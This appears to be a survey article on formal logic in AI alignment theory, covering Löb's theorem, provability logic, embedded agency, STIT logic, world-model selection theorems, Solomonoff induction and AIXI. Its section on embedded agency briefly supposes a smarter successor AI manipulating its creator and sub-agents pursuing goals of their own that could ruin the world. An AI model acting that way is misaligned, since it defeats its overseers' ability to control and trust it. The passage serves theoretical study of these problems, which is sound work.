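# Formal logic in AI alignment theory: agency, intelligence, self-reference, causality and reflective stability

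## Formal systems, provability and Löb's theorem

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Most researchers in the field run experiments on trained models. A smaller group works with definitions and proofs, in a branch they call agent foundations. They study what an agent is, how an agent could reason well about a world that contains it, and when it would keep its goals if it could rewrite its own code. Their main tool is mathematical logic, because an AI system is a program. If it plans to improve itself, or deals with other AI systems, it has to reason about programs, possibly including itself. Logic has had a theory of this kind of self-reference since 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that a system of arithmetic contains sentences about its own proofs.

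Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that testing cannot give designers enough confidence in a system smarter than they are, since the system may find plans that no tester imagined. They want a precise account of the problem such a system has to solve, and they think work on it can begin before anyone builds the system. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. Nobody can run that player, but it makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application came before theory. Their claim is a judgement about risk, which no theorem can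 settle, and it is only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can cost lives.

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, worked on agents that reason by formal proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's source code. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda followed in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (roughly, an agent's readiness to let people correct it), idealised decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning. Two of these topics involve logic especially directly. Logical uncertainty concerns how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical sentence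 that it has neither proved nor refuted, and Vingean reflection concerns how a reasoner can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later regrouped these problems around the embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Its hardest question for logic is what it means to consider an action that one can prove one will not take. Universal induction dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that weighs every computable environment. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so it is not among the computable environments it considers. This raises the question of how such a reasoner could predict a world that contains reasoners like itself. Researchers also use causal models, which diagram which variables influence which, to study what makes a system an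 agent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that both can be measured in an AI system.

The discussion below uses three terms from decision theory. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every sequence of observations an agent might make. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to possible worlds before it observes anything. The expected utility of an action or policy is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

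### Theories, and sentences about proofs

A theory, or formal system, consists of a formal language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence in the list is a theorem.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula: if zero has the property the formula expresses, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Logicians write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ".

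A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but some consistent theories are not sound. An example appears below.

PA's language has terms only for numbers, so it can express claims about proofs only by coding them as claims about numbers. This is called Gödel coding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives an example in which the symbol 0 is assigned 1, the successor sign 2 and the equals sign 5. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers are then used as exponents of successive primes, so the formula's code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every number has only one prime factorisation, the sequence can be recovered from the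 code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the expression for "the successor of 0". A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can also be coded as a number. So can a program's source code, which means that a claim such as "this program outputs 1" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

Checking a proof is mechanical, and PA can express the check as a relation between two numbers, "x codes a proof of the formula that y codes". The sentence □φ, read "φ is provable", is short for "some number codes a proof of φ". Provability, unlike proof-checking, is not decidable. A program that looks for a proof of φ will halt if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

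PA ⊢ φ is a claim we make about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may itself prove (PA ⊢ □φ). If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ, because a proof is finite and PA can carry out the calculation that checks it. We can also infer PA ⊢ φ from PA ⊢ □φ, but this relies on our belief that PA is sound. If PA is sound and proves □φ, then □φ is true, so a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem concerns how much of this belief PA can itself prove.

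### The diagonal lemma

The proof needs a way to build sentences that refer to themselves. Let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, that is, any property of numbers that the language can express. The diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. Informally, D amounts to "I have property A".

The construction substitutes a formula's own code for its variable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* sets it out in full. Let sub(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the number n. This substitution is mechanical, so PA can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x)), let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, D is A(sub(k)). Since k is the code of B(x), sub(k) is the code of B(k), which is D. PA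 can verify this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to A applied to D's code.

Programmers know the same device as quining, the trick by which a program obtains a copy of its own source code. Any theory with enough arithmetic already allows self-reference of this kind, so what follows needs no separate assumption for it. The lemma gives two sentences that PA proves to have the same truth value, but they need not have the same meaning.

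### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that amounts to "I am provable" is provable. Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "I am not provable", is true but has no proof in PA. Henkin's sentence seemed as if it could be either provable or unprovable. Martin Löb answered the question in a 1955 paper, which also contains the more general theorem now named after him. Löb credited that theorem to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

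Löb's paper isolates three facts about □, now known as the derivability conditions. In the order of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* (some authors swap the last two), they are:

- D1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- D3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because PA can check any given finite proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of "if φ then χ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ. D3 says that PA itself proves D1, meaning PA proves that if φ has a proof, then it is provable that φ has a proof.

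Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

For the proof, apply the diagonal lemma to the property "if this is provable, then φ". That yields a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the hypothesis.
2. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), one half of line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from line 3.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 4.
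6. PA ⊢ □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 5 and 6.
8. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 9 and 1.
11. PA ⊢ ψ, from line 10 and the other half of line 2.
12. PA ⊢ □ψ, by D1 from line 11.
13. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 10 and 12.

The proof uses the hypothesis, line 1, only at line 10. The argument up to line 9 holds for any φ and shows that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. If □ meant "is true" instead of "is provable", the hypothesis would be automatically provable for every sentence, and the same thirteen lines would prove every sentence. This is Curry's paradox, and it is one way to see why a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language, as Alfred Tarski showed. Provability avoids the paradox because the theory does not automatically prove the hypothesis for every φ.

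Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, because if PA proves that B is equivalent to □B, then it proves □B → B and therefore B. The result is less strange when B describes a program. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in PA for a proof that it prints 1, and prints 1 if it finds one. PA proves from the code that if such a proof exists, the program prints 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program prints 1, so the search succeeds. Löb's theorem likewise implies that two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, cooperate with each other.

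Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but any real program has to stop searching at some point. Levine lists the quantitative version as an open problem: if the shortest proof of □φ → φ has k symbols, how many might the shortest proof of φ need? A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how long a proof the program should search for.

### Gödel's second theorem

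Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, and it is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, since "if A, then a contradiction" is another way to write "not A". So if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ would give PA ⊢ ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the same argument works for any stronger theory whose axioms can be listed mechanically.

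One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem, and many readers will find this version easier to believe. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then PA remains consistent when ¬φ is added as an axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency, which is equivalent to ¬□φ, the claim that PA does not prove φ. But if PA proved □φ → φ, the enlarged theory would prove ¬□φ from its axiom ¬φ. So PA does not prove □φ → φ.

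Löb's theorem has a corollary that is important for agents that act on proofs. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. Suppose PA ⊢ ¬□φ. Then PA ⊢ □φ → φ, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ φ, and D1 then gives PA ⊢ □φ, which contradicts PA's consistency. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore discover that a proof exists by finding it, but it can never prove in PA that no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues deal with this by using a sequence of stronger theories. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, but neither PA+1 nor any later theory in the sequence can prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

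Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a consistent theory that is not sound. The theory is PA with the added axiom □⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent". It is consistent because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, but it proves the false statement that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. An agent that acts on what it proves can therefore act on a falsehood even if its theory is consistent.

The theorem does not make PA's consistency doubtful or rule out proving it by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's. The theorem also depends on how □ is written. J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this predicate picks out exactly the same sentences as ordinary provability, yet the theory proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's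 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Since Löb's proof uses nothing about □ beyond the derivability conditions, and Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, the predicate must violate D2 or D3. An agent that adopted it to certify itself would therefore lose either the ability to combine proofs or the ability to reason about its own proof-checking, both of which it would need.

### A sentence to test the theorem on

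Löb's theorem conflicts with the natural intuition that PA should be able to prove, at least one sentence at a time, that whatever it proves is true. This seems reasonable because PA's axioms are true and its rules lead from truths to truths.

A Goodstein sequence starts with any number, written in powers of 2, exponents included. The next number comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1. The one after that comes from writing the result in powers of 3, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an astronomically long time. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used methods stronger than PA's to prove the statement G, that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove G, although for each particular starting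 number PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0.

By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove □G → G either. This seems odd from outside PA, because G is true and □G is false, and either fact alone makes the conditional true. PA does prove that if "2 + 2 = 4" is provable then it is true, but only because PA proves the equation itself, and any conditional with a provable conclusion is provable. PA cannot prove □G → G this way because it does not prove G.

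PA cannot prove □G → G because its axioms hold not only for the natural numbers but also in larger structures, called non-standard models. These contain extra "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, G is false but one of the extra elements satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof of G, even though it corresponds to no actual list of sentences. The implication □G → G is therefore false in those models, and PA proves only what holds in all of its models. PA cannot reproduce the informal argument for soundness because that argument relied on a notion of truth for all of PA's sentences at once, which, by Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define.

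One can add □G → G to PA as a new axiom, or add the whole scheme □φ → φ, which logicians call the reflection principle. The resulting theory is stronger than PA, and sound if PA is. But it cannot prove its own reflection principle, in which □ stands for proof in the stronger theory. An agent that wants to justify relying on whatever a successor proves in the same theory faces this problem, which alignment researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

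### Provability logic

The proof of Löb's theorem never looked inside φ, and it used only three facts about □. This suggests studying those facts by themselves, as a small logic. Provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, has sentence letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, the distribution principle □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and Löb's theorem in its internal form:

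□(□A → A) → □A.

GL has two rules, which let one infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A when A is a theorem. The principle □A → □□A, which corresponds to D3, follows from the rest. GL lacks □A → A, which philosophers routinely accept when □ means "it is known that". Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

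In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of PA and reading □ as provability in PA. The result is valuable because a program can decide which formulas GL proves, even though no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

The method is to search for counterexamples among finite trees. Each node of a tree assigns true or false to every letter, and □A is true at a node if A is true at all the nodes above it. GL proves exactly those formulas that are true at every node of every such tree, and the formula's length limits how deep the search has to go. In a tree with a single node, every formula of the form □A is true because there are no nodes above it. If p is false at that node, then so is □p → p, so GL does not prove □p → p. Since □⊥ is true at the same node,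 GL does not prove ¬□⊥ either, which is the modal form of Gödel's second theorem.

GL also provides a way to eliminate self-reference. Suppose that every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) is inside some □. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that the equation p ↔ A(p) then has a solution that does not contain p, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, so his sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Any tautology solves Henkin's equation p ↔ □p. An algorithm finds these solutions, so Barasz and colleagues could describe programs that reason about one another as sets of such equations and compute what each program does. The decision problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, so it is hard in the worst case. But the formulas used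 here are short, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that the software was efficient enough to check the paper's examples.

These results depend on leaving out quantifiers. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that once the language can express "for every x, it is provable that x has this property", the principles of provability valid for PA cannot be mechanically axiomatised. GL can therefore handle a fixed, finite set of programs, each defined by what it can prove about the others, but a claim about every successor an agent might build is quantified and has to be proved by hand in arithmetic.

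## Agency when the agent is part of its world

Most mathematical models of an agent separate it from its world. The agent sends actions through one channel and receives observations through another, and the world is a function from actions to observations. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any sequence of presses. He never needs to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is also dualistic.

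Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, no fixed boundary separates her from it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She can also study and alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant derive four overlapping difficulties from these properties.

The first is choosing an action. Alexei chooses by comparing what one function returns for different inputs. Emmy's action is a fact about the world, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what she compares when she considers the others. The world may also contain copies of her, in which case it is unclear whether she is deciding for one of them or for all.

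Modelling is hard for Emmy because she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about the world. Bayesian reasoning starts from a collection of such hypotheses and discards those that observation contradicts, but the truth is not in any collection she can hold. She may also discover that the concepts used to state her goal match nothing in a better model of the world.

Delegation becomes a problem when Emmy builds a successor more intelligent than she is. She has all the power beforehand, since she decides what to build, but afterwards the successor can outwit her. It would have to serve her goals even though they may be inconsistent and it could easily manipulate her.

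Finally, Emmy has to make sure her own parts don't work against her goals. If she wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, it may propose plans that ruin the world for profit. She could also create a sub-agent with a conflicting goal by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one that pursues a goal of its own.

### A universe that calls the agent

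Logic gives embedding an exact form. A dualistic agent looks for the action a that maximises f(a), where f is a function from actions to scores. For an embedded agent, Demski and Garrabrant replace f with a program U(), the universe, which takes no input and whose code calls the agent's program, A(). In their simplest example the universe returns whatever the agent returns:

U() = 10 if A() = 10, and U() = 5 if A() = 5.

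A() can use quining to contain the source code of U(), and therefore a description of itself. Claims about a program's output can be written as sentences of arithmetic, so an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can search for theorems of the form A() = a → U() = u and take the action with the highest u.

These conditionals replace Alexei's function f, but they are a poor substitute because A() has only one output. All but one of the antecedents are therefore false, and those conditionals are true whatever value u takes. The 5-and-10 problem, discussed under logical counterfactuals, shows how this can lead an agent to take the smaller sum. U() may also call A() twice, or contain a differently written program that always gives the same output as A(), and nothing in the code marks one of these as the agent.

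### What an agent brings about

Philosophical logicians have a theory of agency called STIT, short for "sees to it that". *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto 2020) sets out the standard version, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began to develop in 1988. In this version, time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An action available to an agent at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible if the agent performs it. The agent's available actions divide the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping cells. At a moment m on a history h, an agent sees to it that φ if φ holds at m on every history in the cell that contains h.

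Suppose Alice can press a switch or not, Bob can whistle or not, and a lamp is lit exactly when Alice presses. There are four histories. On the one where she presses and he whistles, Alice's cell contains the two histories where she presses. The lamp is lit on both, so Alice sees to it that the lamp is lit. Bob's cell includes a history where he whistles and the lamp stays dark, so he does not see to it that the lamp is lit.

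This account defines precisely who brings something about, but it leaves open what makes something an agent. The agents are a fixed, finite set of names, and Canavotto notes that "action" and "choice" refer neither to intentions nor to the process of deciding. Since 2006, other logicians have added knowledge and intentions in extensions of STIT. If the set of agents included a coin, with one cell for heads and one for tails, it would be true on some histories that the coin sees to it that it lands heads.

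STIT also fits poorly with A() and U(). It assumes that agents are independent, meaning that every combination of their available actions occurs on some history. If U() runs two copies of A(), no history has one copy returning 5 and the other 10. Canavotto adds causal notions to STIT because it has trouble with agents who do not act independently. But STIT also takes the alternative histories as given. A deterministic program has only one possible run, and Emmy started with the problem of working out what its alternatives are.

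### From competence to a model of the world

Another approach is to ask what a system must contain if it reliably achieves goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a broad class of agents must contain a model of the world. For these agents, the result refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

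The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state in full and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities with bounded error.

Goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. A basic goal is a set of desired combinations of state and action, with an operator that requires the agent to reach the set now, at the next step (○) or eventually (◇). Basic goals can form a chain, and chains can be joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the length of its longest chain. A maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a fixed series of repairs or eventually to find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the agent misses a "next" step, the whole chain fails. Without this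 rule, the agent could retry each step until it succeeded, and its success rate would carry no information about probabilities.

The agent is a policy that takes in the goal as well as the history and returns a single action. Richens and colleagues call it bounded, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth at most n

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves the goal).

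For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The argument requires no assumptions about how the agent was trained or whether its preferences are coherent.

To estimate a transition probability p, one gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability p. The agent can achieve the goal by first signalling "left" and then pressing the button N times with at most k openings, or by first signalling "right" and then pressing it N times with more than k openings. The signals can be any two different first actions. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, so a perfect agent signals left when "at most k" is the more likely outcome. One repeats the query with increasing k until the agent switches to left. A perfect agent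 switches when k reaches the median number of openings, which is close to Np, so dividing that k by N gives an estimate of p. The agent never has to press the button, because the procedure uses only its first action under each goal.

Here is the calculation for p = 0.7 and N = 4.

| k | P(at most k openings) | P(more than k openings) | Perfect agent's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | right |
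| 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | right |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 | left |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | left |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/4. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at k = 2, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and this gives an estimate of 2/4. It cannot switch at k = 1, because 0.08 is less than half of 0.92.

N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1, one sub-goal for the signal and two for each attempt. In terms of the depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

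|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the example, where n is 9, the bound for δ = 0.5 is 0.32, and the actual error of the early switch is 0.2. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it keeps to the same δ on deep enough goals. For p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.05 at depth 201 if δ is 0, and at depth 2,001 if δ is 0.9. When δ is small and n is large, a slightly adjusted estimate has an error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

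The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If p is tiny, the error can be many times larger than p, so a competent agent may have learned nothing about some unlikely transitions. This matters because one use Richens and colleagues propose is to check plans for safety with models extracted from capable agents, and such checks should catch rare disasters.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. An optimal agent for goals that concern only the next state needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any outcome is. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so the agent's choices cannot be used to infer those probabilities.

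Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked, and with goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. This is evidence that the procedure can work even when an agent's competence is uneven. But these agents already had explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one.

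The theorem shows that the policy, taken as a complete record of how the agent would respond to every goal, determines the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan.

### Average competence and hidden states

Their theorem requires a deterministic agent that sees everything and never falls below a fixed standard. Nayebi (2026) relaxes all three conditions in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He calls his results selection theorems because they show which internal structure a demand for good performance selects for.

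Nayebi treats each query as a bet. Regret is the fraction of the best attainable success rate that the agent loses. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is w × 4m/(1 + 2m). For example, if the better side wins 75% of the time, m is 0.25 and regret is two thirds of w, so an agent whose average regret on such bets is at most 0.1 picks the worse side at most 15% of the time. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can pick the worse side when a bet is not close to even.

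In a fully observed environment, this again yields estimates of the transition probabilities, now with a bound on their average error. Because the assumption is weaker, Nayebi's bound contains a term proportional to the average regret that does not shrink as the number of attempts grows, whereas under a worst-case standard, deeper goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

Richens and colleagues had left open what happens when part of the state is hidden. Nayebi addresses this case with an agent that bets on tests, where a test succeeds if a given sequence of actions produces observations of a given kind. Even perfect betting at even odds reveals only whether each test's probability of success is above or below one half. He constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which the same bets are always best but the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the agent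 must also be made to choose between each test and lotteries with different known chances of winning. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and average regret r, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and zero regret therefore give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

He also proves that such an agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the best bets after them are opposite, each with a 75% chance of winning. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret over the pair is at least one third.

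Nayebi draws several corollaries from this, with names that overstate what he proves. "Informational modularity" means that if the tests fall into separate blocks, the memory must keep the distinctions that each block tests, though the proof does not show that it keeps them in separate parts. If the correct bets depend on a hidden regime, the memory must track the regime wherever it matters. Nayebi compares the variables that track it to emotions, but only in their function. Two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have equivalent memories, up to relabelling, provided that neither stores any distinction the tests do not require, which is a strong condition to put on a trained system.

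All these agents are dualistic. Richens and colleagues' agent observes the entire state and acts on it from outside. Nayebi's agent sees less, but it places its bets through a separate channel that, by definition, does not affect the environment. Emmy has no such channel, because anything she does to place a bet is an event in her world and may change what happens next.

### The random policy

Representation theorems are an older way to find beliefs and goals in behaviour. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utility function. Richens and colleagues object that beliefs and a utility function may fit even a policy that picks its actions at random. If every outcome has the same utility, for instance, every action is optimal, so random choice counts as rational whatever beliefs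 one assigns. Yet a system needs no knowledge of the world to act at random. Being able to ascribe a world model to an agent is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything, and one might suspect that the newer theorems have the same fault.

They respond that their methods recover the environment's true dynamics, not just a set of beliefs that happens to fit the behaviour. This depends on the competence assumption, which compares the agent's success with what is actually achievable. Nayebi's estimator for randomising agents illustrates this. If a policy tosses a fair coin between left and right on every query, the estimator returns ½ for every transition in every environment. The estimator always produces a number, but that number reflects the environment only if the agent's regret is low. On lopsided bets, the coin-tosser's regret is close to one half.

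This answers the objection for agents that succeed in the test environment, but not for agents that act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. For those, Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure recovers that model. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can measure the agent's beliefs but does not prove that the agent has any.

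Both theorems also assume the goal is known, because the experimenter supplies it with each query. Levine points out that one cannot recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. For example, a robot that avoids a door may want to stay out of the room behind it, or may want to get in but believe the door is locked.

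## Intelligence as universal prediction, and agents that must predict themselves

The competence theorems compare an agent with the best policy in one environment. Solomonoff induction sets a standard for prediction across all computable environments, and AIXI sets one for action.

### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and must give a probability for each next bit. A hypothesis ν assigns to every finite string x the probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. Solomonoff's predictor is the mixture

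ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. After x, the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This is ordinary Bayesian updating from a prior that favours simple hypotheses.

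Since the sum includes every hypothesis, it is at least as large as any single term, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x). This property is called dominance. Let a predictor's loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Dominance then implies that ξ's total loss exceeds ν's by at most K(ν), however long the sequence. If a 100-bit program describes the sequence exactly, that hypothesis has no loss, so ξ's total loss is at most 100. ξ can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

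Solomonoff induction uses every hypothesis about sequences whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It uses this larger class instead of only the computable probability distributions because no program can list exactly those, since no program can tell which programs always halt. Some hypotheses in the larger class have probabilities that add up to less than 1, because a program may run forever without producing another bit. The class also contains ξ itself, but ξ's forecasts are ratios of two numbers that are each approximated from below, and no program can compute them to a guaranteed accuracy. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a similar problem arises if the machines can consult a deterministic oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. The oracle adds hypotheses to the class, and the machines still cannot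 compute the best predictor for it.

### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

AIXI uses the same mixture to choose actions. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis now gives the probability of a sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions, and ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) is the weighted sum of these probabilities. If m is the last step, AIXI chooses

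a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

The formula works from right to left. It finds the best last action for every possible history up to that step, then the best action one step earlier, assuming the best last action will follow, and so on back to the present. For an unlimited future, discount weights on the rewards keep their sum finite.

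In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on the same idea. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ ranges over computable environments and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy scores well if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count most.

The expected reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of the expected rewards in each. AIXI maximises such a sum, so it has the highest possible score by construction when the score uses the same class of environments and the same weights. Its score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is the right ideal. Both definitions depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but the constant can be large compared with the lengths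 of the shortest programs, which have most of the weight. If one agent does better in a maze and another does better at a card game, the choice of language can determine which agent counts as more intelligent.

### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI uses ξ's forecasts, which are not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not among the first one's hypotheses.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, however large the computer it runs on. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

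The same conflict arises in games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, then whatever the outcome, the loser would have chosen differently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) observe in *Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts, does not remove the difficulty. A player with this oracle can predict ordinary programs, but not other players that use it.

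In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, see one another's moves and choose the best response to their beliefs. They assumed that each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. They showed that play then comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. To guarantee a grain of truth, one needs a class of strategies and a prior over that class such that a player who holds this prior has a best strategy in the same class.

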